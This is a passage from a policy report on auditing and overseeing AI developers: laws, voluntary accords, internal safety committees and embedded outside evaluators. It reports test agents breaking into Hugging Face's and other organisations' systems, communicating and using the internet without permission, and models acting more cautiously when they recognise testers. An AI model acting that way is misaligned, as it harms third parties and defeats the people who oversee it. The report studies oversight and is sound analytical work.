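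Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these and related duties, describes any important deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

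The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The law does not expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped design, but it requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards, which usually restrict such audits.

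Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. That is true of the processes, but the company writes the framework and sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so an auditor could honestly report full compliance with a weak framework. The law also does not explicitly require the auditor to test a model.

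The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The first penalty is no larger than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. A company worried about its reputation would still comply, but the penalty gives it little reason to pay for a deep audit instead of a shallow one.

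The law also requires more timely reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A custodian could act on reports like these, but the law requires companies to send them to the state, and the auditor has no duty to check them as they arrive.

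### Outside tests and self-assessment in the EU

Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter calls for qualified, independent evaluators to test these models for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company may skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it looked early for suitable evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

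Unlike the Illinois auditor, these evaluators might find that a model can help someone design a dangerous virus even though its developer followed every step of its own framework. But they can't veto the company's decision to release the model.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act relies on conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. The term suggests an outside examiner, but providers may assess most of the listed uses themselves. Article 43 of the Act sets out the procedures:

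- **Most listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage:** the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration that the system complies. No notified body takes part.
- **Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition:** the provider may check its own system only if it fully applies the relevant European standards or official specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
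- **AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices:** the AI requirements become part of the product's existing assessment by a notified body.

Because most of the European standards are still unpublished, most providers of biometric systems would probably need a notified body for now.

The provider of the hospital's triage software could therefore put it on the market based on its own assessment, whereas software that also diagnosed patients would usually need a notified body's approval. The danger to patients differs much less than the procedure, since someone with sepsis can die from waiting too long as well as from a wrong diagnosis.

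A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but it is also the first to judge whether an update is substantial. The provider described the April update as a speed improvement and would probably have seen no need for a new assessment. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so for triage software the same company can perform both the check before sale and much of the monitoring afterwards.

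### The White House accord

Leading American developers have also promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

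The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have a team monitor risks, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. All of this is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have made a public promise, but the government has not created a legal duty, as reflected in the headline of Duball's IAPP article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

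The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, as the news outlet Semafor reported that day. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the report, which calls the accord "nonbinding". The White House published the commitments the same evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

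| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Assign a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

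As Stan points out, the auditor has a start date but no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the board committee met. That might be long enough for an AAL-1 assessment of one system, but an AAL-2 audit takes months. The minimum standards for safety controls are also not due until 31 January, so the auditor may have little to check before then. At its first meeting, the committee will probably have to rely mainly on the company's own account.

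The accord also leaves continuous monitoring of the models to an internal team of employees. The outsider conducts audits, but nobody from outside has the lasting responsibility that defines a custodian.

In the Fortune opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm for a narrow test of controls that the firm had helped design, another could commission a long investigation by outsiders, and both would have kept their promise. Desai also warns that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system.

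Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and proposes remedies that include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules could help established firms like Schellman by keeping out competitors. The objection is still good, and Krywko's reporting supports it. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1, a first set of standards for evaluations of frontier AI, which calls for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results. Companies could adopt it without waiting for the government.

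Qualifications would be hard to define even in good faith. Desai notes that people who can test a model may know little about examining a company's controls, and vice versa. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also considers access to staff more important than access to documents, because an auditor with a million documents but nobody to ask can't get anything done.

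### How long a fault lasts between checks

A simple formula shows how much the timing of checks matters. Suppose that faults arise at random times, that an overseer checks the system every T days, and that each check has a probability p of finding a fault that is present. On average, the first check comes T/2 days after the fault begins. The overseer needs an average of 1/p checks to find the fault, so another (1/p − 1) intervals pass after the first check. The mean time that a fault lasts is therefore:

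T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If a thorough yearly audit finds 80% of the faults present each time, a fault stays in place for about 274 days on average. If a quick weekly check finds only 30%, the average is about 20 days. Even a perfect yearly audit would leave faults in place for half a year on average. The weekly check would do as badly as the 80% audit only if it found about one fault in 40 each time.

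In the hospital example, the faulty update ran for 50 days and ranked about 45 extra patients too low. If it had run for 274 days, it would have ranked about 250 extra patients too low.

The formula assumes that the hospital repairs a fault as soon as the overseer finds it and that nobody else finds it first. It also assumes that every check has the same chance of finding the fault, regardless of earlier results. The last assumption is the least realistic, because an overseer who misses a fault once will often miss it again for the same reason.

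Suppose the weekly look finds 30% of faults on average because it finds 90% of one kind, which makes up a third of the total, and none of the rest. Faults of the visible kind last about four days. The hidden ones would last indefinitely, even if someone looked every day. If a yearly audit finds 80% of the hidden faults, they last 274 days on average, and the average for all faults is about 184 days instead of 20. Reducing that average much further would require finding the hidden faults sooner.

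The custodian could easily have missed the triage fault. It reviewed 600 visits each month and made sure that half involved an interpreter. If it had chosen all 600 at random, only about 48 would have involved an interpreter. If it had also looked only at the total number of mistakes, the update would have added three or four to the usual 48 or so mistakes a month, less than the ordinary monthly variation. The custodian would have needed more than a year of results to notice the increase.

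Tests of the most capable models may miss a fault because the models respond to who is testing them. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to, even when the tasks are the same. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A custodian who ran the same recognisable test every week could therefore get the same misleading result each time.

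Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when there is no sign that anyone is checking. A custodian with continuous access to records of ordinary use could do this more easily than an auditor who visits once a year. Steinhardt doubts that random samples are enough, because they do not help anyone anticipate problems.

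## Can a committee or trust inside the company do the job?

A committee or trust inside an AI company can do part of a custodian's job. It can even have the power to stop a model's release, which outside auditors and evaluators lack. Its main weakness is that it usually learns about problems from the people it oversees.

Three existing bodies offer some evidence of how much this matters. OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt releases, and Anthropic has a trust that appoints directors. Meta created a board of outside experts to rule on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

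| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Part-time directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic | Outside experts whom Meta cannot dismiss over their decisions |
| What it may decide | Whether OpenAI must add safeguards or halt a release | Who fills a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board | Whether a particular post stays up |
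| What it can see | At least what the company's board sees on safety | Not public | The disputed post, and what Meta supplies about its systems |
| What it has done | Formally requested two delays | Appointed directors who now hold a majority | Made more than 200 binding decisions and 300 recommendations |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit had kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion.

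The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it in return for promises about safety. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI places the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit's board. The committee's members therefore owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, not to the company.

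Under the memorandum, the committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A separate contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity.

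The committee has used its power at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of OpenAI's promises. It finds the delays encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for them. The delays also do not show what would happen if the company refused.

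The committee's resources are harder to judge. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

Yet the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A committee without staff could therefore get some if the board asked.

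Nine of the eleven people on that board also sit on the company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only exception. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board and to the committee. On the company's board he is only a non-voting observer. The memorandum had required a second director of this kind by late October. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, concludes that the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

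Christiano is at least unlikely to reassure the company out of politeness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the new director puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. The statement also urges the public to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Christiano is an independent-minded critic, but also a former insider who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021.

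Other members have closer ties to the business. Inside Philanthropy lists Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, as a committee member. According to Not For Private Gain, Quora's chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. By the coalition's count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market before Christiano joined.

A subtler conflict arises because much of the nonprofit's wealth is in company shares. Even a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board oversees a business whose success pays for the nonprofit's grants. The memorandum forbids directors to consider shareholders' finances in safety decisions, but nobody can easily check whether they did.

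### The Hugging Face incident

During internal security tests at OpenAI in July 2026, the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the most serious known test of the committee. Two OpenAI publications, the August technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together let readers reconstruct what staff knew and decided.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
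|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an AI agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who later handled the response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were misusing an internal server | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
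| 5 July | The server had failed, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, closed the known security holes and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The known holes were closed | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
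| 19–21 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | Staff stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and told the public |
| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Staff therefore had two weeks after the June alert to stop the tests, which would probably have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In its August post, OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident, and that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

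OpenAI has published much less about the committee's part. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a review overseen by the committee and described regular briefings to the committee on new security controls. The technical report adds that OpenAI's established safety governance processes covered the investigation and the repairs. All of this came after the break-in. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in September, the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether it had any role in the decisions that led to the incident.

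If the committee knew about the warnings and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger. More likely it did not know, because even the people leading the response on 5 July had not realized that agents in separate tests were communicating. A report to the committee that week might have described a server fault that staff had found and fixed. The committee would have needed the May observation as well to see a pattern.

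More frequent meetings would have helped only a little. If the committee had met once a month, there would have been a roughly even chance of a meeting in the two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, and about a one in fifteen chance of one between the discovery on 5 July and the restart on 7 July. Only a rule requiring staff to call the committee would have involved it reliably.

OpenAI has since adopted clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a test. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI does not specify in either of its August accounts when staff must tell the committee.

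A review before release would not have prevented the break-in either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could probably have ordered the tests to stop. But OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the committee's right of approval or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether restarting a dangerous test requires the committee's consent.

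OpenAI could answer some of these questions in the annual report on its mission, which the memorandum also requires. It had not published the first report by the time of Not For Private Gain's September review. The coalition asked that the report cover the committee's role in the incident, the committee's staff and budget, and whether its contractual rights would survive the sale of shares to the public that OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

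California has since sued both the company and the nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state has yet to prove these claims. If they are true, a committee that waits for managers to volunteer information could easily miss most of the incidents.

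### Where the committee's information comes from

The memorandum gives the committee's chair, Kolter, a right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. Kolter also receives everything the board receives about AI safety. This prevents managers from telling the directors about a danger while keeping it from Kolter, but it does not help if managers tell neither.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described this weakness before the restructuring. At that time, OpenAI's chief executive chose the members of its Safety Advisory Group, after consulting the board. The group's staff review evidence of dangerous abilities, and the board relied on them for the information it needed to restrain the chief executive. OpenAI's August report still describes the group as an internal body that makes recommendations to the company's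 leadership.

An earlier OpenAI board had already found it hard to oversee a chief executive it did not trust to keep it informed. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman because, in their words, he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days Altman was back and most of those directors were leaving. They had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. D'Angelo is the only one of them still on the board.

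Caputo concludes that a board needs safety staff inside the company who can disagree with the chief executive without risking their jobs. The board could approve their appointments and protect them from dismissal, and the company could give them a budget that does not depend on its growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow the company down and take resources from products.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows why such protection might matter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee a week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They maintain that they acted within the company's norms, and that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is only their side of the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But if employees believe,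 rightly or not, that they could be fired for speaking up, less information will reach the committee.

Written policy can also leave staff unsure of the committee's role. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the framework, the current version dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. An engineer who followed it carefully would not have learned that this power existed.

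### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences safety by choosing directors, who oversee the managers. Caputo describes the trust as a body whose members have no financial interest in the company and whose power was meant to grow over time. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that directors appointed by the trust held a majority on Anthropic's board by July 2026.

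A board majority can replace the chief executive, move money into safety research or change the company's plans, while a committee with a veto can only block decisions. But the trustees exercise this power only through the directors. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors, who might disagree.

Anthropic's directors also have looser legal duties than OpenAI's. Both companies are public benefit corporations, but Yoshino and Lemos describe the duty of Anthropic's directors as balancing the mission against profit. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit on safety questions. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the purpose in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Conscientious directors could disagree about whether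 this purpose calls for delaying a powerful model or releasing it before a less careful competitor releases its own.

Yoshino and Lemos consider the trust innovative but make three criticisms of it. Anthropic has not published the trust's governing agreement, the trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override the trust through powers that outsiders poorly understand. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board, and the changes they recommend would make AI companies' overseers more like that board.

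Short terms are a problem mainly if management renews them, because a trustee who needs its approval every year would have a reason to avoid conflict. The risk from the override depends on how many shareholders must agree to use it. If nearly all must agree, they could probably use it only in an extreme case, but if a small group of large investors is enough, they could overrule the trust once its decisions cost them a lot of money. The secrecy is the most serious of the three problems because publishing the agreement would let outsiders check who renews the terms and who can use the override.

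The trust also has no public record of decisions to compare with Kolter's testimony. Yoshino and Lemos describe its operations as almost completely opaque. Trustees may have privately raised concerns that changed Anthropic's plans, or may never have raised any.

The power to appoint directors would also have little effect on daily security, because trustees who choose directors have no direct say in how staff or vendors set up a test. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain attributes this to an outside vendor's configuration mistake, which left the models in an improperly isolated environment.

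### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board has the longest public record of the three. Facebook created it after scandals over privacy, election interference and human rights abuses damaged public trust in the company. *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by the board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), describes the arrangement. The company must obey the board's decisions on individual cases, must respond publicly to its recommendations, and cannot dismiss members for decisions it dislikes.

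A typical case concerns whether Meta should remove or restore one post. For example, Meta's software removed posts about breast cancer because they contained nudity, and failed to detect that they were meant to raise awareness. The board can order Meta to restore such a post, but it can only recommend that Meta change the software or the rule.

Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part. Because of some of them, Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, and it has a procedure for wars, riots and other crises.

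The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines full and partial adoption and gives a small wording change the same weight as the redesign of a whole system. A company could adopt three-quarters of the recommendations and reject all the expensive ones. The board may also avoid recommending things that Meta would never accept. A better test would be how often Meta did something costly that it would not otherwise have done, but nobody can measure that directly.

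Much of this arrangement would work badly for AI safety. Users know when Meta removes their posts and can appeal, but when a company tests a dangerous model carelessly, the people at risk usually don't know, so nobody brings a case. The patients in the hospital example were in the same position.

Meta can usually restore a post it removed by mistake, although even then delay does damage. The board criticised a programme that gave posts by some high-profile users an extra review, which left rule-breaking posts online for days, while they spread fastest. With AI, the damage may be irreversible. A company cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and a ruling in August would not have undone the break-in at Hugging Face.

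The division between binding and advisory powers would also cause trouble. Meta's board makes binding decisions about individual posts but can only advise on the design of systems. In AI safety, most of the important decisions concern design, such as how to isolate a test or whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. If an AI company copied Meta's arrangement, its overseers could bind it on individual chatbot answers but only advise it on the dangers that worry people most.

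Finally, the board can judge posts against international human rights law, which Meta did not write and cannot change. AI has no equally established standard for how much risk is acceptable. An AI company's overseers would probably have to start from the company's own thresholds, although OpenAI's committee can be stricter.

The duty to respond publicly would transfer more easily. Yoshino and Lemos propose that overseers of AI companies publish reasoned decisions and that the companies answer them. OpenAI's committee could do this with few changes. It could report each formal request for a delay, the type of risk and the company's response, omitting details that would help an attacker.

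### What companies promise in writing

Most AI developers have promised much less independent oversight than these three examples might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 comparison that found few board committees responsible for AI safety, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

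The median score for governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each point would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other area. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting arrangements that competitors have already put in writing.

Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and the other three scored 25%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, a team of employees who check other departments and usually report to the board. Such a team can tell directors what a project's managers have left out. Many of the policies also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

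These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI received a high score for its board committee. Yet seven months later, its staff resumed a dangerous test two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. The public still does not know whether the committee heard about it.

### Which decisions suit an inside body

An internal committee or trust is well suited to deciding whether a company should release a new model. The company can prepare the evidence because it knows the decision is coming, and the committee or trust can insist on more before it agrees. A delay of a few weeks costs money but rarely puts anyone in danger. OpenAI's committee delayed models without a lawsuit or a long negotiation over access.

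Part-time directors are poorly suited to handling emergencies because they cannot respond to an alert at two in the morning. They could still decide in advance when staff must stop a test, and require their own approval before it restarts. Such a rule might have helped on 7 July. To get approval, the security team would have had to explain what the agents had been doing on the server and ask whether other teams had seen anything similar, and someone might then have mentioned what happened in May.

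Slow, hidden faults are even harder for the committee to catch, because no alert or planned decision brings them to its attention. In the hospital example, suppose a committee of the hospital's board had overseen the triage software instead of an outside custodian. In April the manager responsible for the software would have told the committee, truthfully, that an update had made the software faster and had passed its tests. The committee could have suspended the software at any time, but without the custodian's monthly sample it would have had no reason to.

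A board committee could arrange such checks too, if it had a few staff of its own with access to incident records and test results. It could also ask internal auditors to report to it directly, or give employees a protected way to contact it. At OpenAI, it could question the outside assessors who began work there in November 2026 under the programme described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The committees promised under the White House accord will need similar sources of information.

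## What happened when outside evaluators were let into AI companies?

In 2026 outside evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found problems that the companies' own staff had missed. But the companies chose what the evaluators could examine and had a say in what they could publish.

Until then, most outside evaluators tested a model through an external connection shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many dangers depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants to work as an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this argument.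 But it is right about the procedures, because testing a finished model cannot show whether staff read the alerts about it.

### The visits of March to August

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic in March and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. In July and August, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident.

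METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the OpenAI visit. The investigators had seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could ask what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company carried out its own investigation and repairs. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' behaviour, but not why staff restarted the tests on 7 July or what the Safety and Security Committee knew.

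The evaluators could not query the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The evaluators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for it. But OpenAI gave them more than a thousand records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

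The length of the investigators' access affected what they understood. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 records from a wider search, some of which they already had. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

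Even with more time, the investigators could not have settled whether the evidence was intact. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator-level control of the computers that stored their messages, and OpenAI copied those messages on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. If a custodian had stored a verification code for each day's records, the investigators could have checked whether the messages had been changed.

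OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the visit. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to have AI agents help read the records.

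METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider how the report's wording might affect future invitations.

### What company heads promised in September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team "ongoing access" to the company. Charnock and colleagues report that the team would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Amodei also proposed that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and other parties' confidential information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

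Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. Later that month OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that an attacker could use, if the delay has a fixed limit. Without a limit, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by repairing the problem slowly.

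### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend.

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors: whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.
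- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, although it will also publish some of them.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It may set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have also reached a preliminary agreement on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
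- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, from early December, examining whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two sides intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.

These terms are narrower than the promises of September.

| | September promises | OpenAI's November agreements |
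|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic: whether the company follows its stated safety practices | Assigned topics, such as one training run or a selection of tests |
| Duration | Anthropic: ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Access | Both companies: comparable to that of employees | Selected models, records and staff; at Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides on requests for more |
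| Company's say over publication | Anthropic: specified kinds of redaction, and none merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Only Amodei's promise specified the duration and the limits on redaction, so the table partly measures OpenAI against a rival's promise. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman pledged to do the same as Anthropic. Altman's own words on access are clear enough, and Transluce says the access it has received is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

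NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

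OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to keep outsiders off Slack, because its channels mix safety matters with personal information and business plans.

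The restriction on conversations is still a serious weakness. An evaluator confined to one training run and a list of approved colleagues probably would not have connected the warnings that different teams saw before the Hugging Face break-in, though one who could talk to anyone might have. Employees with concerns may also stay silent if OpenAI will find out that they spoke to an evaluator.

According to a statement from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These rights do not give the evaluators more access, but they make an unreasonable refusal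 more embarrassing.

The ban on publishing results about internal models has no such remedy. If Transluce had been studying the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in and had seen the danger, its present terms would have barred it from publishing its results.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce may also raise concerns with the committee directly if OpenAI's managers do not resolve them. The committee has lacked a source of information independent of those managers, so this may prove the most useful term in the agreement.

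The new assessments are also much larger than the earlier ones. The March visit took one person about 15 working days, and the investigation in July and August took at most 18 person-days on site. Six people working for four months amounts to roughly 500 person-days. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary invitation, and also to conclude that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

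It is unclear what Anthropic has put in place since September. Evaluators are still examining the company, since NPR mentions a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, but one report does not fulfill Amodei's promise of a permanent team.

### Seven questions for any agreement

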